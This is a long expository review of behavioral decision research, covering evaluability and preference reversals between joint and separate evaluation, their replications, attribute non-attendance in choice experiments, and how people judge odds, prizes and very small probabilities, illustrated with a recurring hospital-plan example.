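Hsee ran this test with CD changers, machines that hold several compact discs. One model held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students read that total harmonic distortion measures sound quality and that less is better. Some also learned that most models on the market range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). All the students then stated how much they would pay for one or both models.

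| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, saw one | $222 | $177 |

Students who did not know the range showed the usual reversal. Those who knew it offered $36 more for the better-sounding model when they saw both models and $45 more when they saw only one. Most of the change came from the poorer-sounding model. Students who saw it alone offered $79 less if they knew the range and could tell that 0.01% was close to the worst on the market, while those who saw the better-sounding model alone offered only $10 more if they knew the range.

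The range had this effect even though the students still found distortion harder to judge than disc capacity. It raised their average rating of how well they could judge distortion from 1.98 to 2.53 on the four-point scale, still well below the rating of about 3.2 for disc capacity.

The result also separates evaluability from prominence. Knowing the range gives people no reason to change how much they care about sound quality relative to capacity, so if the reversal had come from a difference in the attributes' importance, it should have persisted when they were told the range.

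A reversal can also appear when an attribute becomes easier to evaluate. Hsee described two television sets to 98 students using unexplained scores. One set scored 90 for picture clarity and 9 for its warranty, and the other scored 40 and 18. With neither score explained, the set with the clearer picture drew higher offers whether students saw both sets or only one, though not reliably when they saw one. Hsee then explained that the warranty score was the length of the warranty in months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw one now offered somewhat more for the longer warranty. This last difference could have been chance (p = 0.12), but the overall shift between seeing both sets and seeing one was reliable.

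Better information about one attribute can therefore reduce the influence of another that remains hard to evaluate. For example, if a hospital plan explains its price in detail but gives the data-loss figure without explanation, the manager might give less weight to data loss.

Telling people the range of an attribute does not always make it easier to evaluate. In a 1997 study by Nowlis and Simonson, people who chose among microwave ovens favored cheap models such as a $139 Goldstar, while people who rated the same ovens favored better brands such as a $179 Panasonic. Telling people that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 did not reduce the discrepancy. Hsee and colleagues reply that most people already know what a microwave costs, and that a $40 difference may even look smaller when people know that prices span $200.

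Easier comparison does not remove every kind of preference reversal. In the classic kind, people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize, but put a higher price on a bet with a low chance of a large prize. Making the bets easier to compare during pricing did not reduce these reversals, according to *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*. These reversals arise between two tasks, choosing and pricing, whereas Hsee's students named a price in every condition.

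### Precise numbers that people cannot evaluate

A distortion of 0.003% is an exact figure, like the $50 price of the traveler's hotel room, and the students in the CD-changer study knew what it measured. But without the range of distortion values, most of them had little idea whether 0.003% was good.

A 1992 survey by Desvousges and colleagues gives an extreme example. Separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Everyone knows that 200,000 is more than 2,000, but few people know how many birds die each year or how many deaths would be a serious loss. Hsee and colleagues treat the result as a real-life version of the flat line in the test-score study. They cite later work by Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that quantity affected people's answers much more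 when each person valued several quantities.

*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* assumes that most people find it easier to judge the share of a charity's budget that goes to overhead than its cost-effectiveness, because they don't know how cost-effective charities usually are.

*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that attributes people can easily evaluate alone are often qualitative, while those that require a comparison are almost always quantitative. The torn cover and the number of dictionary entries fit this pattern. But students had little trouble evaluating GPA and disc capacity, which are also numbers. Numbers are hard to evaluate when they are unfamiliar, as most are to people new to a field.

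A number that relates more directly to what people care about is not always easier to evaluate. Cholesterol is only an indirect measure of health, yet Hsee and colleagues point out that someone familiar with cholesterol readings may find them easier to evaluate than health itself.

### General evaluability theory

In *General Evaluability Theory*, Hsee and Zhang (2010) extended the hypothesis beyond reversals. They proposed three factors to specify when people react differently to different values of an attribute they care about, such as income, gas prices or air temperature, and when people mispredict these reactions in themselves or others.

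Three factors affect how easy an attribute is to evaluate. Two of them, evaluation mode (joint or separate) and the person's knowledge of the attribute, appear in the experiments above. The third is the nature of the attribute, meaning whether people have an inborn sense of what is good or bad on it or have to learn one. For example, people can tell that a freezing room is too cold without statistics or a second room to compare it with, but they have to learn what level of harmonic distortion is good or bad.

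Seeing values side by side, knowing about the attribute and having an inborn sense of it can each help a person evaluate a value when the other two are missing. A novice can rank two distortion figures side by side, an audio engineer can judge one alone, and anyone can judge the temperature of a room. People should be least sensitive to an attribute when all three are missing. A hospital manager who has never moved records and sees only Plan A seems to be in this position, although Hsee and colleagues did not think that the probability of winning a gamble was particularly hard to evaluate alone.

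Researchers can also use the theory to measure evaluability without asking people how much they know. If people's judgments differ between the two modes, that is a sign that they cannot evaluate the attribute consistently. *On the Evaluability of Effort* applies this method to people's judgments of how much effort memory, movement and perception tasks require.

### When less looks better

In the programmer and CD-changer studies, each option was better in some way, so a person could reasonably prefer either. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, looked for cases where one option was plainly worth less than the other, but people would value it more when each person saw only one of the two.

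In the first study, 83 students imagined receiving a farewell gift from a friend and rated the friend's generosity. Those who imagined a $45 wool scarf from a store whose scarves cost between $5 and $50 gave an average rating of 5.63 out of 6. Those who imagined a $55 wool coat from a store whose coats cost between $50 and $500 gave an average of 5.00. Hsee argued that the students could not easily judge whether $45 or $55 was generous, but could see that the scarf was near the top of the store's price range for scarves and the coat near the bottom of the range for coats.

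In the second study, students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. The third study used life-size drawings instead of measurements, and the larger serving now exactly filled its cup. In the fourth, students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24 plus 16 cups and saucers, 7 intact and 9 broken.

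| | Larger option, saw one | Smaller option, saw one | Larger option, saw both | Smaller option, saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream, with measurements | $1.66 | $2.26 | $1.85 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | $1.80 | $2.23 | $2.02 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | $23.25 | $32.69 | $32.03 | $29.70 |

Students who saw only one set of dinnerware paid 29% less when it included the 16 additional cups and saucers. Those who saw both sets paid more for the larger one, as they did for the larger servings of ice cream.

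Nobody in these studies knowingly preferred less, because only the experimenter could see that one group had offered more for 7 ounces of ice cream than another group had for 8. Hsee expected the effect to be less likely among people in the ice-cream business, who know what 8 ounces is worth without needing to look at the cup.

The same reasoning applies to proportions. Hsee and colleagues imagine one program that saves 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second only 4,000, but Hsee and colleagues predict that when people see only one of the programs, the second will get more support, because 80% sounds like a lot and 20% does not. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues had similarly found that a program that would save a given number of human lives received more support when fewer people were at risk.

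### Do the reversals replicate?

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, registered their plans in advance and repeated three of these studies with 403 people. The table shows effect sizes, which give the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The separate columns show how strongly people favored the smaller option, and the joint columns how strongly they favored the larger one.

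| | Separate, original | Separate, replication | Joint, original | Joint, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 0.70 | 0.99 | not tested | not reported |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising part of the finding held up in all three studies, although the ice-cream effect was less than half its original size. The part that seemed obvious held up less well, since people who saw both dinnerware sets barely favored the one with more intact pieces, and the true effect could be zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.23). The replication's joint effects are only roughly comparable with the original figures because they use a slightly different measure, based on each person's own difference between the two options.

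In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated the programmer study with 896 Americans, who picked salaries in steps of $10,000, and found a similar pattern. People who saw one candidate offered about $10,500 more to the candidate with the higher GPA than to the one with more experience. The effect size was 0.46, compared with 1.28 in the original study. Among people who saw both candidates, the higher-GPA candidate's advantage shrank to about $1,000, which could easily have been chance. Almost all of the change came from the more experienced candidate, whose average offer rose by about $9,000.

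Wong and Feldman suggest that the five-point GPA scale may have confused people, because American universities now use a four-point scale, but they think it more likely that preferences about such candidates have changed since the 1990s.

In both replications, seeing the options together made people much less likely to favor the option that looked better alone. The evidence that it makes them favor the other option is weaker. A manager who sees both hospital plans will probably give the risk of data loss more weight than a manager who sees only one, but that may not change the decision.

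A 2025 SIPS conference talk about the replication of Hsee's studies, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition*, was more skeptical, concluding that the proposed mechanism may be wrong if comparison does not lead people to value the larger option more. The dinnerware result casts doubt on Hsee's assumption that buyers should care only about the number of intact pieces. Nine broken cups and saucers are a nuisance to throw away, and they may suggest that the rest of the set is poorly made. If people dislike the broken pieces for reasons like these, comparing the sets should not change that. This explanation is compatible with evaluability, but it makes the dinnerware study a poor test of it.

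*The Closing-the-Gap Effect* describes a full reversal that evaluability cannot easily explain. Its 273 participants rated how likely they were to buy candy from students raising money. People who saw one student were more likely to buy if the student was close to the fundraising goal (5.78, compared with 5.33 for one farther away). People who saw both were more likely to buy from the one farther from the goal (5.90, compared with 4.73). Evaluability determines how much an attribute counts, but here closeness to the goal seems to have counted in opposite directions. Comparison must have changed what people wanted to achieve, perhaps by making them think about which student needed more help.

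### Do the options themselves show what is normal?

Even a single unfamiliar value is a clue to what is normal, although the evaluability hypothesis assumes that someone who sees only that value has little to judge it by. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2014 that people use the options in front of them to estimate how an attribute is distributed, and that reversals between joint and separate evaluation can follow from sensible estimates.

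Suppose students who see only one candidate guess that a typical applicant has written about as many KY programs as that candidate, whether 10 or 70. Each candidate then looks average on experience, so the salary offers depend on GPA. Students who see both candidates might guess that 40 is typical, which makes 70 look impressive and 10 look meager. Even if all the students want the same things in a programmer, they can reasonably offer different salaries because they have different beliefs about how much experience is typical.

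Sher and McKenzie tested this in two stages, using a version of the programmer problem. One group saw one or both candidates, named salaries, and then estimated what low, average and high levels of experience would be among applicants. These estimates differed greatly depending on which candidates people had seen. A second group received the estimates as background information. Although each person in this group evaluated only one candidate, the salaries they named showed the same reversal as the first group's.

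Beliefs about what is normal are therefore enough to produce a reversal. The experiment does not show whether direct comparison has a further effect. Hsee's results do not settle this either, because under both accounts, the CD-changer reversal should disappear once students know the range of distortion ratings. They can then evaluate a single rating, and they don't need to guess what is normal from the models they see.

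An experiment could separate the accounts by making the second option uninformative. Researchers could show people two CD changers and explain that a computer had picked one model's distortion rating at random, so it didn't show what ratings are normal on the market. If people use the second option only to learn what is normal, the random rating should not affect what they would pay for the real model. If comparison matters in itself, they should still pay more for the real model when the random rating is bad than when it is good.

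Another approach is to tell everyone the full distribution in advance and measure any difference that remains between the two modes. The CD-changer study did nearly this and found no reliable difference, but with only about 34 students in each of its six groups, it could not rule out a modest one.

Dean and Enke have developed a related economic model, in which a reference point reduces people's uncertainty about what an option is worth. The model accounts for differences between joint and separate evaluation, and predicts that reference points have the most influence when people are very unsure of an option's value but know the reference point well. This was true of the students who learned the range of distortion ratings, since they knew almost nothing about distortion but had the exact best and worst ratings.

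If Sher and McKenzie are right, people who see one option reason better than the reversals suggest, but they can still reach a bad decision. A manager who sees only Plan A and concludes that 1 in 1,000 is a normal risk has made a reasonable guess from a single case. The guess will mislead if Plan A is unusual, and a plan chosen for being quick and cheap may well be riskier than most.

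## Which attributes are dropped when there are many to compare?

Most experiments on prominence and evaluability use two options that differ on two attributes, so dropping one leaves only one to decide by. Real lists are longer, and someone comparing twelve plans on eight attributes can drop three and still make trade-offs among the other five. The classic experiments don't show which three people would drop.

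Economists have collected much of the evidence on longer lists of attributes, mainly because ignored attributes distort their estimates. In a discrete choice experiment, people make a series of choices between options described by the same attributes, whose values change from one choice to the next. Researchers use the answers to estimate, for example, what people would pay for a better vaccine. The calculation normally assumes that everyone considers every attribute. Ignoring an attribute throughout the series is called attribute non-attendance.

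### How researchers detect an ignored attribute

The simplest way to find out which attributes people drop is to ask them. In *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013) had 571 Norwegian doctors choose 12 times between two medicines for the same patient, then say which attributes they had ignored. Only 9% said they had ignored effectiveness, while 16% said this of the patient's preference, about a quarter of each of two kinds of cost, and 26% of their own experience with the medicine.

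People may not know which attributes they ignored, so researchers also infer this from their choices. In the standard model, each option has a value V, the weighted sum of its attributes, and the probability of choosing it is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. Ignoring an attribute means giving it a weight of zero. Researchers divide respondents into classes, fix a different set of weights at zero in each class, and estimate how many people belong to each. With five attributes, there are 32 possible classes.

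As with the traffic programs, it is hard to tell a weight of zero from a small one. If half of people give safety a weight of 2 and the other half ignore it, 69% will choose a plan that is one unit safer, the same share as if everyone gave safety a weight of 0.8. Repeated choices by the same people help separate the two cases, but each person usually makes about a dozen at most.

Models that assume everyone who considers an attribute gives it the same weight tend to count people with weak preferences as ignoring it. When Hole and colleagues let the weights vary, their estimates of non-attendance, the share of people who ignore an attribute, fell markedly. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) reports that many high rates in other research were also artifacts of restrictive models. Its flexible model of travel choices found non-attendance only for waiting time, at about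 23%. That figure may be partly an artifact too, because the model did not allow for people who like waiting.

Eye tracking avoids the statistics but measures only whether people look at an attribute. In *An Exploratory Application of Eye-Tracking Methods in a Discrete Choice Experiment*, Vass, Rigby and colleagues (2018) recorded the gaze of 40 women as each chose 11 times between two breast screening programs and no screening. The programs differed in the chance of detecting a cancer, the risk of unnecessary follow-up and the cost. The women made 24 of the 440 choices without looking at the cost, eight without looking at the risk and one without looking at the chance of detection.

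What the women said they ignored only partly matched where they looked. Those who said they had ignored the risk still looked at it for 1.4 seconds per choice, compared with 2.0 seconds for the others. Those who said they had ignored the cost looked at it about as long as everyone else. The women looked at the cost in about 95% of choices, but it had no reliable effect on what they chose, so some of them seem to have read it and then dropped it.

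In *Lost in the crowd*, another eye-tracking study, 32 people chose between conventional and complementary medicine, with options described by three to eight attributes. At least 88% of participants looked at every attribute when there were three, but only about half did when there were eight. Those who skipped any missed fewer than two on average, so even with a long list, people did not rely on just one or two attributes, as the lexicographic rule would.

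### How common is it?

In *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026) summarize Petrolia and Hwang's review of 32 articles. On average, 47% of respondents considered every attribute, 30% ignored the cost and 42% ignored at least one other attribute. But the share who considered every attribute ranged from 6% to 100%, so we can infer little about any particular decision from the average.

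Some of this variation comes from the researchers' choices. *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement* compares surveys in which people chose between two health states, each described by five attributes. When the two states differed on every attribute, an estimated 22% to 28% of people considered all five, depending on how the researchers had generated the pairs. People also use up to 20% more of the attribute information when their choices have real consequences, according to the review *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*.

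Some apparent non-attendance is probably just carelessness. Hindsley and colleagues reanalyzed two surveys using only two classes of respondents, one that considered every attribute and one that ignored them all. They put 24% of 906 Florida residents in the class that ignored every attribute in a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay, and 45% of 485 anglers in a survey about charter fishing trips. People in this class are choosing at random rather than simplifying the decision.

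### Is risk ignored more than other attributes?

If risk were especially easy to ignore, people should ignore it more often than other attributes in health surveys, which often present it beside benefits and costs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, asked 1,576 Chinese adults to choose between vaccines that differed in effectiveness, protection period, adverse reactions (mild or none) and price. They fitted one model in which everyone who considered an attribute gave it the same weight, and another in which those weights could differ between people.

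The paper's totals for how many respondents ignored each attribute do not always match its breakdown of respondents into classes. For example, it reports that 27% ignored adverse reactions in the simpler model, but this leaves out a class of 20% who considered only effectiveness and so also ignored adverse reactions. The table gives both sets of figures.

| Share ignoring the attribute | Same weights, as reported | Same weights, adding up the classes | Different weights, as reported | Different weights, adding up the classes |
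|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 73% | 73% | 64% | 44% |
| Protection period | 43% | 49% | 7% | 2% |
| Adverse reactions | 27% | 47% | 7% | 2% |
| Effectiveness | 30% | 30% | 21% | 32% |

Price is the most ignored attribute in every column. The rank of adverse reactions depends on the model and the calculation used, but in the better-fitting model, hardly anyone ignored them. This attribute was also unusually easy to evaluate because it had only two values, one of which was "none".

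Cost is usually the attribute people drop in other settings too. A review of 20 environmental studies, cited by Hindsley and colleagues, found that between 60% and 90% of respondents ignored it. Survey respondents do not have to pay, and people are used to getting many of the goods free, like breast screening in Britain. A hospital manager with a budget is unlikely to ignore cost so readily.

People can also use risk to simplify a choice. *The Role of Attribute Screening and Choice Set Formation* reports that in three of four health surveys, people seemed to screen out some options before weighing the rest, based partly on each option's combination of benefits and risks. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, a survey of patients with a blood cancer, some patients always chose the treatment with the lower risk of death or hospitalization, so the benefits no longer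 influenced their choices. The researchers could not tell whether these patients were extremely averse to risk or wanted to avoid the effort of a trade-off.

So these surveys don't support the idea that people ignore risk more than other attributes. The same may not be true of the hospital plans, though, because a health survey puts the risk in its own row for every option and usually explains it. The risks in these surveys are also often large. In the breast screening study, the risk of unnecessary follow-up went up to 20%, 200 times Plan A's chance of losing the records.

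### Attributes that only some options report

Outside surveys, options often come with different information. One plan may give a chance of data loss while another says nothing about it.

In a 1974 study, Slovic and MacPhillamy asked people to compare two students and predict which would get better grades in college. Each student had scores on two tests, but only one test was common to both. For instance, both might have a score for English, while one also had a score for quantitative ability and the other for motivation. People gave the common test more weight than the tests that only one student had taken. Most of them had not intended to do this and did not realize that they had.

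Evaluability is one possible explanation. Someone comparing two students can compare their English scores with each other, but if only one student's motivation score is given, they have to judge that score by itself. A person can therefore evaluate one attribute jointly and another separately at the same time.

Kivetz and Simonson extended the finding to consumer choice in 2000. Buyers favored the option that was better on the attribute for which every option had a value, and they tended to interpret the missing values in ways that supported that option. Kivetz and Simonson also showed that missing information can make preferences run in a circle. Imagine three hospital plans that each leave out one figure:

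| | Duration | Chance of data loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 5 days | not given | $30,000 |
| Plan 2 | 9 days | 1 in 10,000 | not given |
| Plan 3 | not given | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 |

A manager who compares two plans only on the attribute for which both give a figure will prefer Plan 1 to Plan 2 because it is quicker, Plan 2 to Plan 3 because it is safer, and Plan 3 to Plan 1 because it is cheaper. The manager's final choice then depends on which pair is compared last.

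This gives a more specific prediction than "people ignore risk". Almost any plan has a price and a duration, but a chance of failure is easier to leave out. If only one plan states its risk, the manager is likely to give that risk less weight, however much they care about it, because they can't compare it with the risks of the other plans.

### Does pressure favor bad news?

People in a hurry don't necessarily drop warnings when they drop other attributes. In a 1974 study by Peter Wright, students judging cars under time pressure relied on fewer attributes but gave more weight to unfavorable information. Looking for good reasons to reject options, such as a serious risk, is a quick way to shorten a list.

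Whether a drawback gets this extra attention seems to depend on how important the attribute is. In *Attribute Dismissal and Valence Effects in Preferential Decision Processing* (Hair and Bond, 2017), 204 people read about a restaurant's twelve attributes and wrote down their reactions. On attributes that people generally consider important, such as food safety, participants wrote about 76 characters in response to bad news and 60 to good news. On unimportant ones, such as free wi-fi, the figures were 64 and 62, too close to tell apart. Participants later said they had dismissed 27% of the bad news about unimportant attributes as irrelevant or unnecessary, but less than 2% of the bad news about important ones.

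Hair and Bond found a similar pattern in memory. People choosing among three cars with twelve attributes each could later identify 81% of the bad values on the attributes they had rated most important, compared with 55% of the good values. On the least important attributes, the bad values lost this advantage, and after a correction for guessing, people remembered the good values better.

These experiments measured attention and memory, not how much weight an attribute had in the final choice. Participants were also told which values were good and which were bad. The cars' values were given as "good", "bad", "very good" or "very bad", and the restaurant's attributes had green or red lights beside them. A manager who reads "1 in 1,000" gets no such label, and the figure can attract extra attention as bad news only if the manager can tell that it is bad.

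### Choosing and rejecting

People who use elimination by aspects choose by rejecting options, which may change what they look for. Eldar Shafir argued in 1993 that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. If so, an option with striking strengths and weaknesses should do well when people choose and badly when they reject.

In his best-known problem, people decided a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. One group was asked which parent should get custody, and 64% named the second parent. Another group was asked which parent should be denied custody, and 55% also named the second parent. If the wording of the question made no difference, the two figures would add up to about 100%, but they added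 up to 119%.

*Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. The total for the custody problem was 102%. Two problems, both about lotteries, gave results like Shafir's, four showed no effect, and two showed the opposite effect. One of those last two was the only problem with three options.

Chandrashekar and colleagues thought their data fitted an idea that Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997. Wedell suggested that people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to every difference between the options when they choose. The option that looks better overall would then have a larger advantage when people choose than when they reject.

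Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the materials were out of date. People they surveyed now saw the "average" parent's working hours and stable social life as attractive, so that parent was no longer neutral. They wrote two new versions with pretested attributes. In one, 71% awarded custody to the parent with the mixed record and 57% denied it, for a total of 128%. The total for the other version was 119%. The replication team answered that researchers can't know which materials have aged until they repeat the original studies.

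Shafir and Cheek accept that Wedell's mechanism and plain mistakes may also contribute. Mistakes alone probably don't explain the 128%. If 71% really preferred the parent with the mixed record, about two thirds of the people asked to deny custody would have had to misread the question for 57% to deny it to that parent. So the effect seems real for options designed to produce it, but it does not occur reliably whenever people are asked to reject an option.

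The effect of elimination is therefore uncertain. According to Shafir's account, asking the hospital manager which plan to strike off should draw attention to Plan A's risk of data loss, but according to Wedell's, the same question should make all the differences between the plans count for less, including the difference in that risk.

### More options and more attributes

Researchers have mostly studied importance and evaluability separately. González-Vallejo and Moran studied them together in 2001, asking how reversals between joint and separate evaluation depend on an attribute's importance. Evaluability alone is not enough to cause a reversal. If the hospital manager cares little about data loss, the manager will still prefer Plan A after seeing both plans, even though the tenfold difference is then obvious.

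In two of the experiments in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the preference reversal that the original pair produced. Research on choice makes it clearer why a third option matters. In *Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice*, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood (2024) asked 954 people to choose among three products, one of which was a decoy meant to make one of the others more appealing. Some decoys were slightly worse than that product on both attributes, while others made it look like a compromise.

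The decoys worked when the attributes had different units, such as gigahertz for a laptop's speed and gigabytes for its memory. They mostly failed when both attributes were quality ratings on the same scale. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons people make. With different units, people compare speed with speed and memory with memory, and the decoy makes the product most like it look good in both comparisons. On a common scale, people can also compare one product's speed rating with another's memory rating, which cancels much of that advantage. Days, dollars and chances of data loss have different units, so a weak third plan could shift the manager's choice between A and B.

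Two-option experiments are therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of an effect in a longer list, but a poor guide to its size. They also don't show how adding options differs from adding attributes. Adding options makes a hard attribute easier to evaluate, provided that every option reports it. For example, a manager comparing twelve plans that all state their chance of data loss can see whether 1 in 1,000 is the worst of them. Adding attributes doesn't help the manager evaluate that figure, and makes the manager more likely to skip it.

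## Are probabilities and delays ignored?

People don't generally drop probabilities (such as the chance of data loss) or delays (such as the time before a bad plan does damage) first when they simplify a decision, though this is often claimed. People who rate a simple bet respond more to the odds than to the prize, and those who choose between two payments usually take the sooner one, so they must have noticed the delay. Both attributes do lose their influence under certain conditions, which differ for a large probability, a tiny one and a delay.

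### People rate bets by their odds

*The Affect Heuristic and the Attractiveness of Simple Gambles* (Bateman, Dent and colleagues, 2007) describes a pilot study in which 297 University of Oregon students each rated one bet from 0 (not at all attractive) to 20 (extremely attractive). The table shows the average ratings.

| Chance of winning | $3 prize | $6 prize | $9 prize | $12 prize | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
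| 7/36 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 14/36 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 21/36 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| 28/36 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 9.4 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 10.8 | |

Quadrupling the chance of winning more than doubled the average rating, while quadrupling the prize raised it by 1.4 points, which could have been random variation. A 28/36 chance of $3 and a 7/36 chance of $12 have the same expected winnings, about $2.33, yet students rated the first bet 13.2 and the second 6.2. Prizes ten times as large had a similarly weak effect in a later study.

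*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) attributes this to evaluability. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, with an even chance as a natural midpoint, so people can tell that 7/36 is a poor chance of winning. Prizes have no such limits, so whether $9 is good depends on what other prizes are available.

The same reasoning applies to percentages. In an unpublished study by Slovic, people rated their support for an airport safety measure from 0 to 20. Some read that it would save 150 lives, and their average rating was 10.4. Others read that it would save a certain percentage of 150 lives at risk, and their average ratings were 13.6 for 98%, 12.9 for 95%, 11.7 for 90% and 10.9 for 85%. Only the ratings for 98% and 95% differed reliably from 10.4, but even saving 85%, or about 128 lives, got no less support than saving 150.

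The odds matter much less when people state a price, as they did for Mellers and colleagues. In a similar experiment reported by Slovic and colleagues, people rated the bet with better odds higher 80% to 90% of the time, but priced it higher only 10% to 15% of the time. This fits scale compatibility, since a price and a prize are both in dollars.

*How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004) reports results that are hard to reconcile with the idea that odds are easier to evaluate than prizes. Participants either chose which bet to play or named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. With both methods, they preferred high-variance bets (typically a small chance of a large prize) when they evaluated bets separately, and low-variance bets when they evaluated them in pairs. If people could judge odds in isolation but not prizes, evaluating bets separately should have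 shifted their preference toward low-variance bets. So probabilities may have an advantage only when people rate how attractive bets are.

### Does a small loss make a bet better?

If people underrate a $9 prize because they have nothing to compare it with, giving them a comparison should raise their ratings. Slovic and Tversky tested this by making a bet slightly worse. The original bet offered a 7/36 chance of $9 and otherwise nothing. In the new version, players who did not win $9 lost 5 cents. When each person saw only one of the bets, the worse bet got much higher ratings.

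McKenzie and Sher (2020), in *Gamble evaluation and evoked reference sets*, repeated the experiment with students in San Diego and added a version that described the second outcome as losing $0.00. The Oregon and East Anglia results in the table are from Bateman and colleagues. The English students saw the same numbers in pounds and pence.

| Outcome for players who don't win $9 | Oregon | East Anglia | San Diego |
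|---|---|---|---|
| Win nothing | 9.4 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Lose 5 cents | 14.9 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Lose 25 cents | 11.7 | 12.6 | not tested |
| "Lose $0.00" | not tested | not tested | 14.1 |

When 44 students in East Anglia saw both versions of the bet, they rated the original 13.1 and the one with the loss 9.8, so people do not simply enjoy the risk of a small loss. The result is therefore another case of the less-is-better effect, which Hsee found with ice cream and dinnerware.

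Slovic and colleagues think that the 5-cent loss makes $9 look large, so people start to take the prize into account. Bateman and colleagues found some direct support by asking 285 students how they felt about the $9. When the alternative was winning nothing, 9% gave the prize one of the two highest ratings, compared with 44% when the alternative was losing 5 cents. They also cite evidence that the effect comes mainly from people who are good with numbers, perhaps because they are more likely to compare the two amounts.

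McKenzie and Sher, who explained reversals as sensible guesses about what is normal, explain this result in a similar way. Someone who rates a bet from 0 to 20 has to decide what would deserve a 20. People do this by thinking of similar things, which is why they may call a woman of 5 feet 7 inches fairly tall and a man of the same height fairly short. They compare a bet with no losses to other bets with no losses, where the worst possible result is winning nothing. They compare a bet with a 5-cent loss to other bets that can lose money, and 5 cents is about as small as a loss can be. The bet with the loss gets a higher rating because people compare it with worse bets, even if they don't value it more.

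Two of their results support this account. Winning $0.00 and losing $0.00 are the same outcome, so $9 should be equally easy to evaluate in both versions, but the ratings were 8.1 for the winning version and 14.1 for the losing version. Bateman and colleagues had found a similar gap and attributed it to the more positive tone of losing nothing, a separate explanation from evaluability.

The other result comes from a bet with a 7/36 chance of losing $9. Adding a 5-cent loss raised the bet's average rating from −6.5 to −2.4 on a scale from −10 to +10. If the 5-cent loss made the $9 more vivid, the rating should have fallen.

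McKenzie and Sher also tested whether the small loss changes decisions as well as ratings. A dollar price means the same thing whatever other bets a person has in mind. In their better-designed pricing experiment, students would pay an average of $2.90 for the original bet and $3.25 for the one with the loss, a difference that could easily have been chance. Without the five students who offered more than the $9 they could win, the averages were $2.80 and $2.84.

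The evidence from choices is mixed. When students in Oregon could take $2 for certain instead of playing, 33% of those offered the original bet chose it, compared with 61% of those offered the bet with the loss. In Scotland, with £2 as the alternative, the figures were 42% and 63%. But the difference was not reliable in either place when the certain amount was doubled. In San Diego, the 5-cent loss made no reliable difference in three experiments with $2 as the alternative, though it did in one with $3.

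So the small-loss effect mostly reflects how people use a rating scale, and its effect on their decisions is weaker and less regular. This also weakens the evidence from the 16 bets, because a student who reads about a $12 prize may compare the bet with others that have similar prizes. The rating would then not show how much more the student would like $12 than $3. The ratings show that people can tell a good chance from a poor one, but not that they would neglect the prize when they choose.

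### Why are very small probabilities different?

Knowing that probabilities run from 0 to 1 helps people judge 7/36, but not the hospital's risks. Plan A's 1 in 1,000 and Plan B's 1 in 10,000 are both close to 0 and only 0.09 percentage points apart. A manager who sees either figure alone can tell that data loss is very unlikely, so either plan sounds good. Giving the chance of keeping the records instead doesn't help, because 99.9% and 99.99% both sound excellent.

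In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) studied whether people without special training could tell how safe different chemical plants were when the risks differed by factors of ten. They told people how likely a serious accident was at a plant and compared that risk with others, such as the risk of dying in a car accident.

Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need fairly rich context before they can judge differences between low probabilities, specifically comparison scenarios at other points on the probability scale that evoke their own feelings of risk. The researchers considered evaluability a useful explanation. People needed less context in Hsee's CD-changer study, where the best and worst distortion ratings on the market were enough. A manager may know that the chance of data loss usually lies between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 500, and so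 be able to rank a plan, without any sense of how much a 1 in 1,000 risk should worry them.

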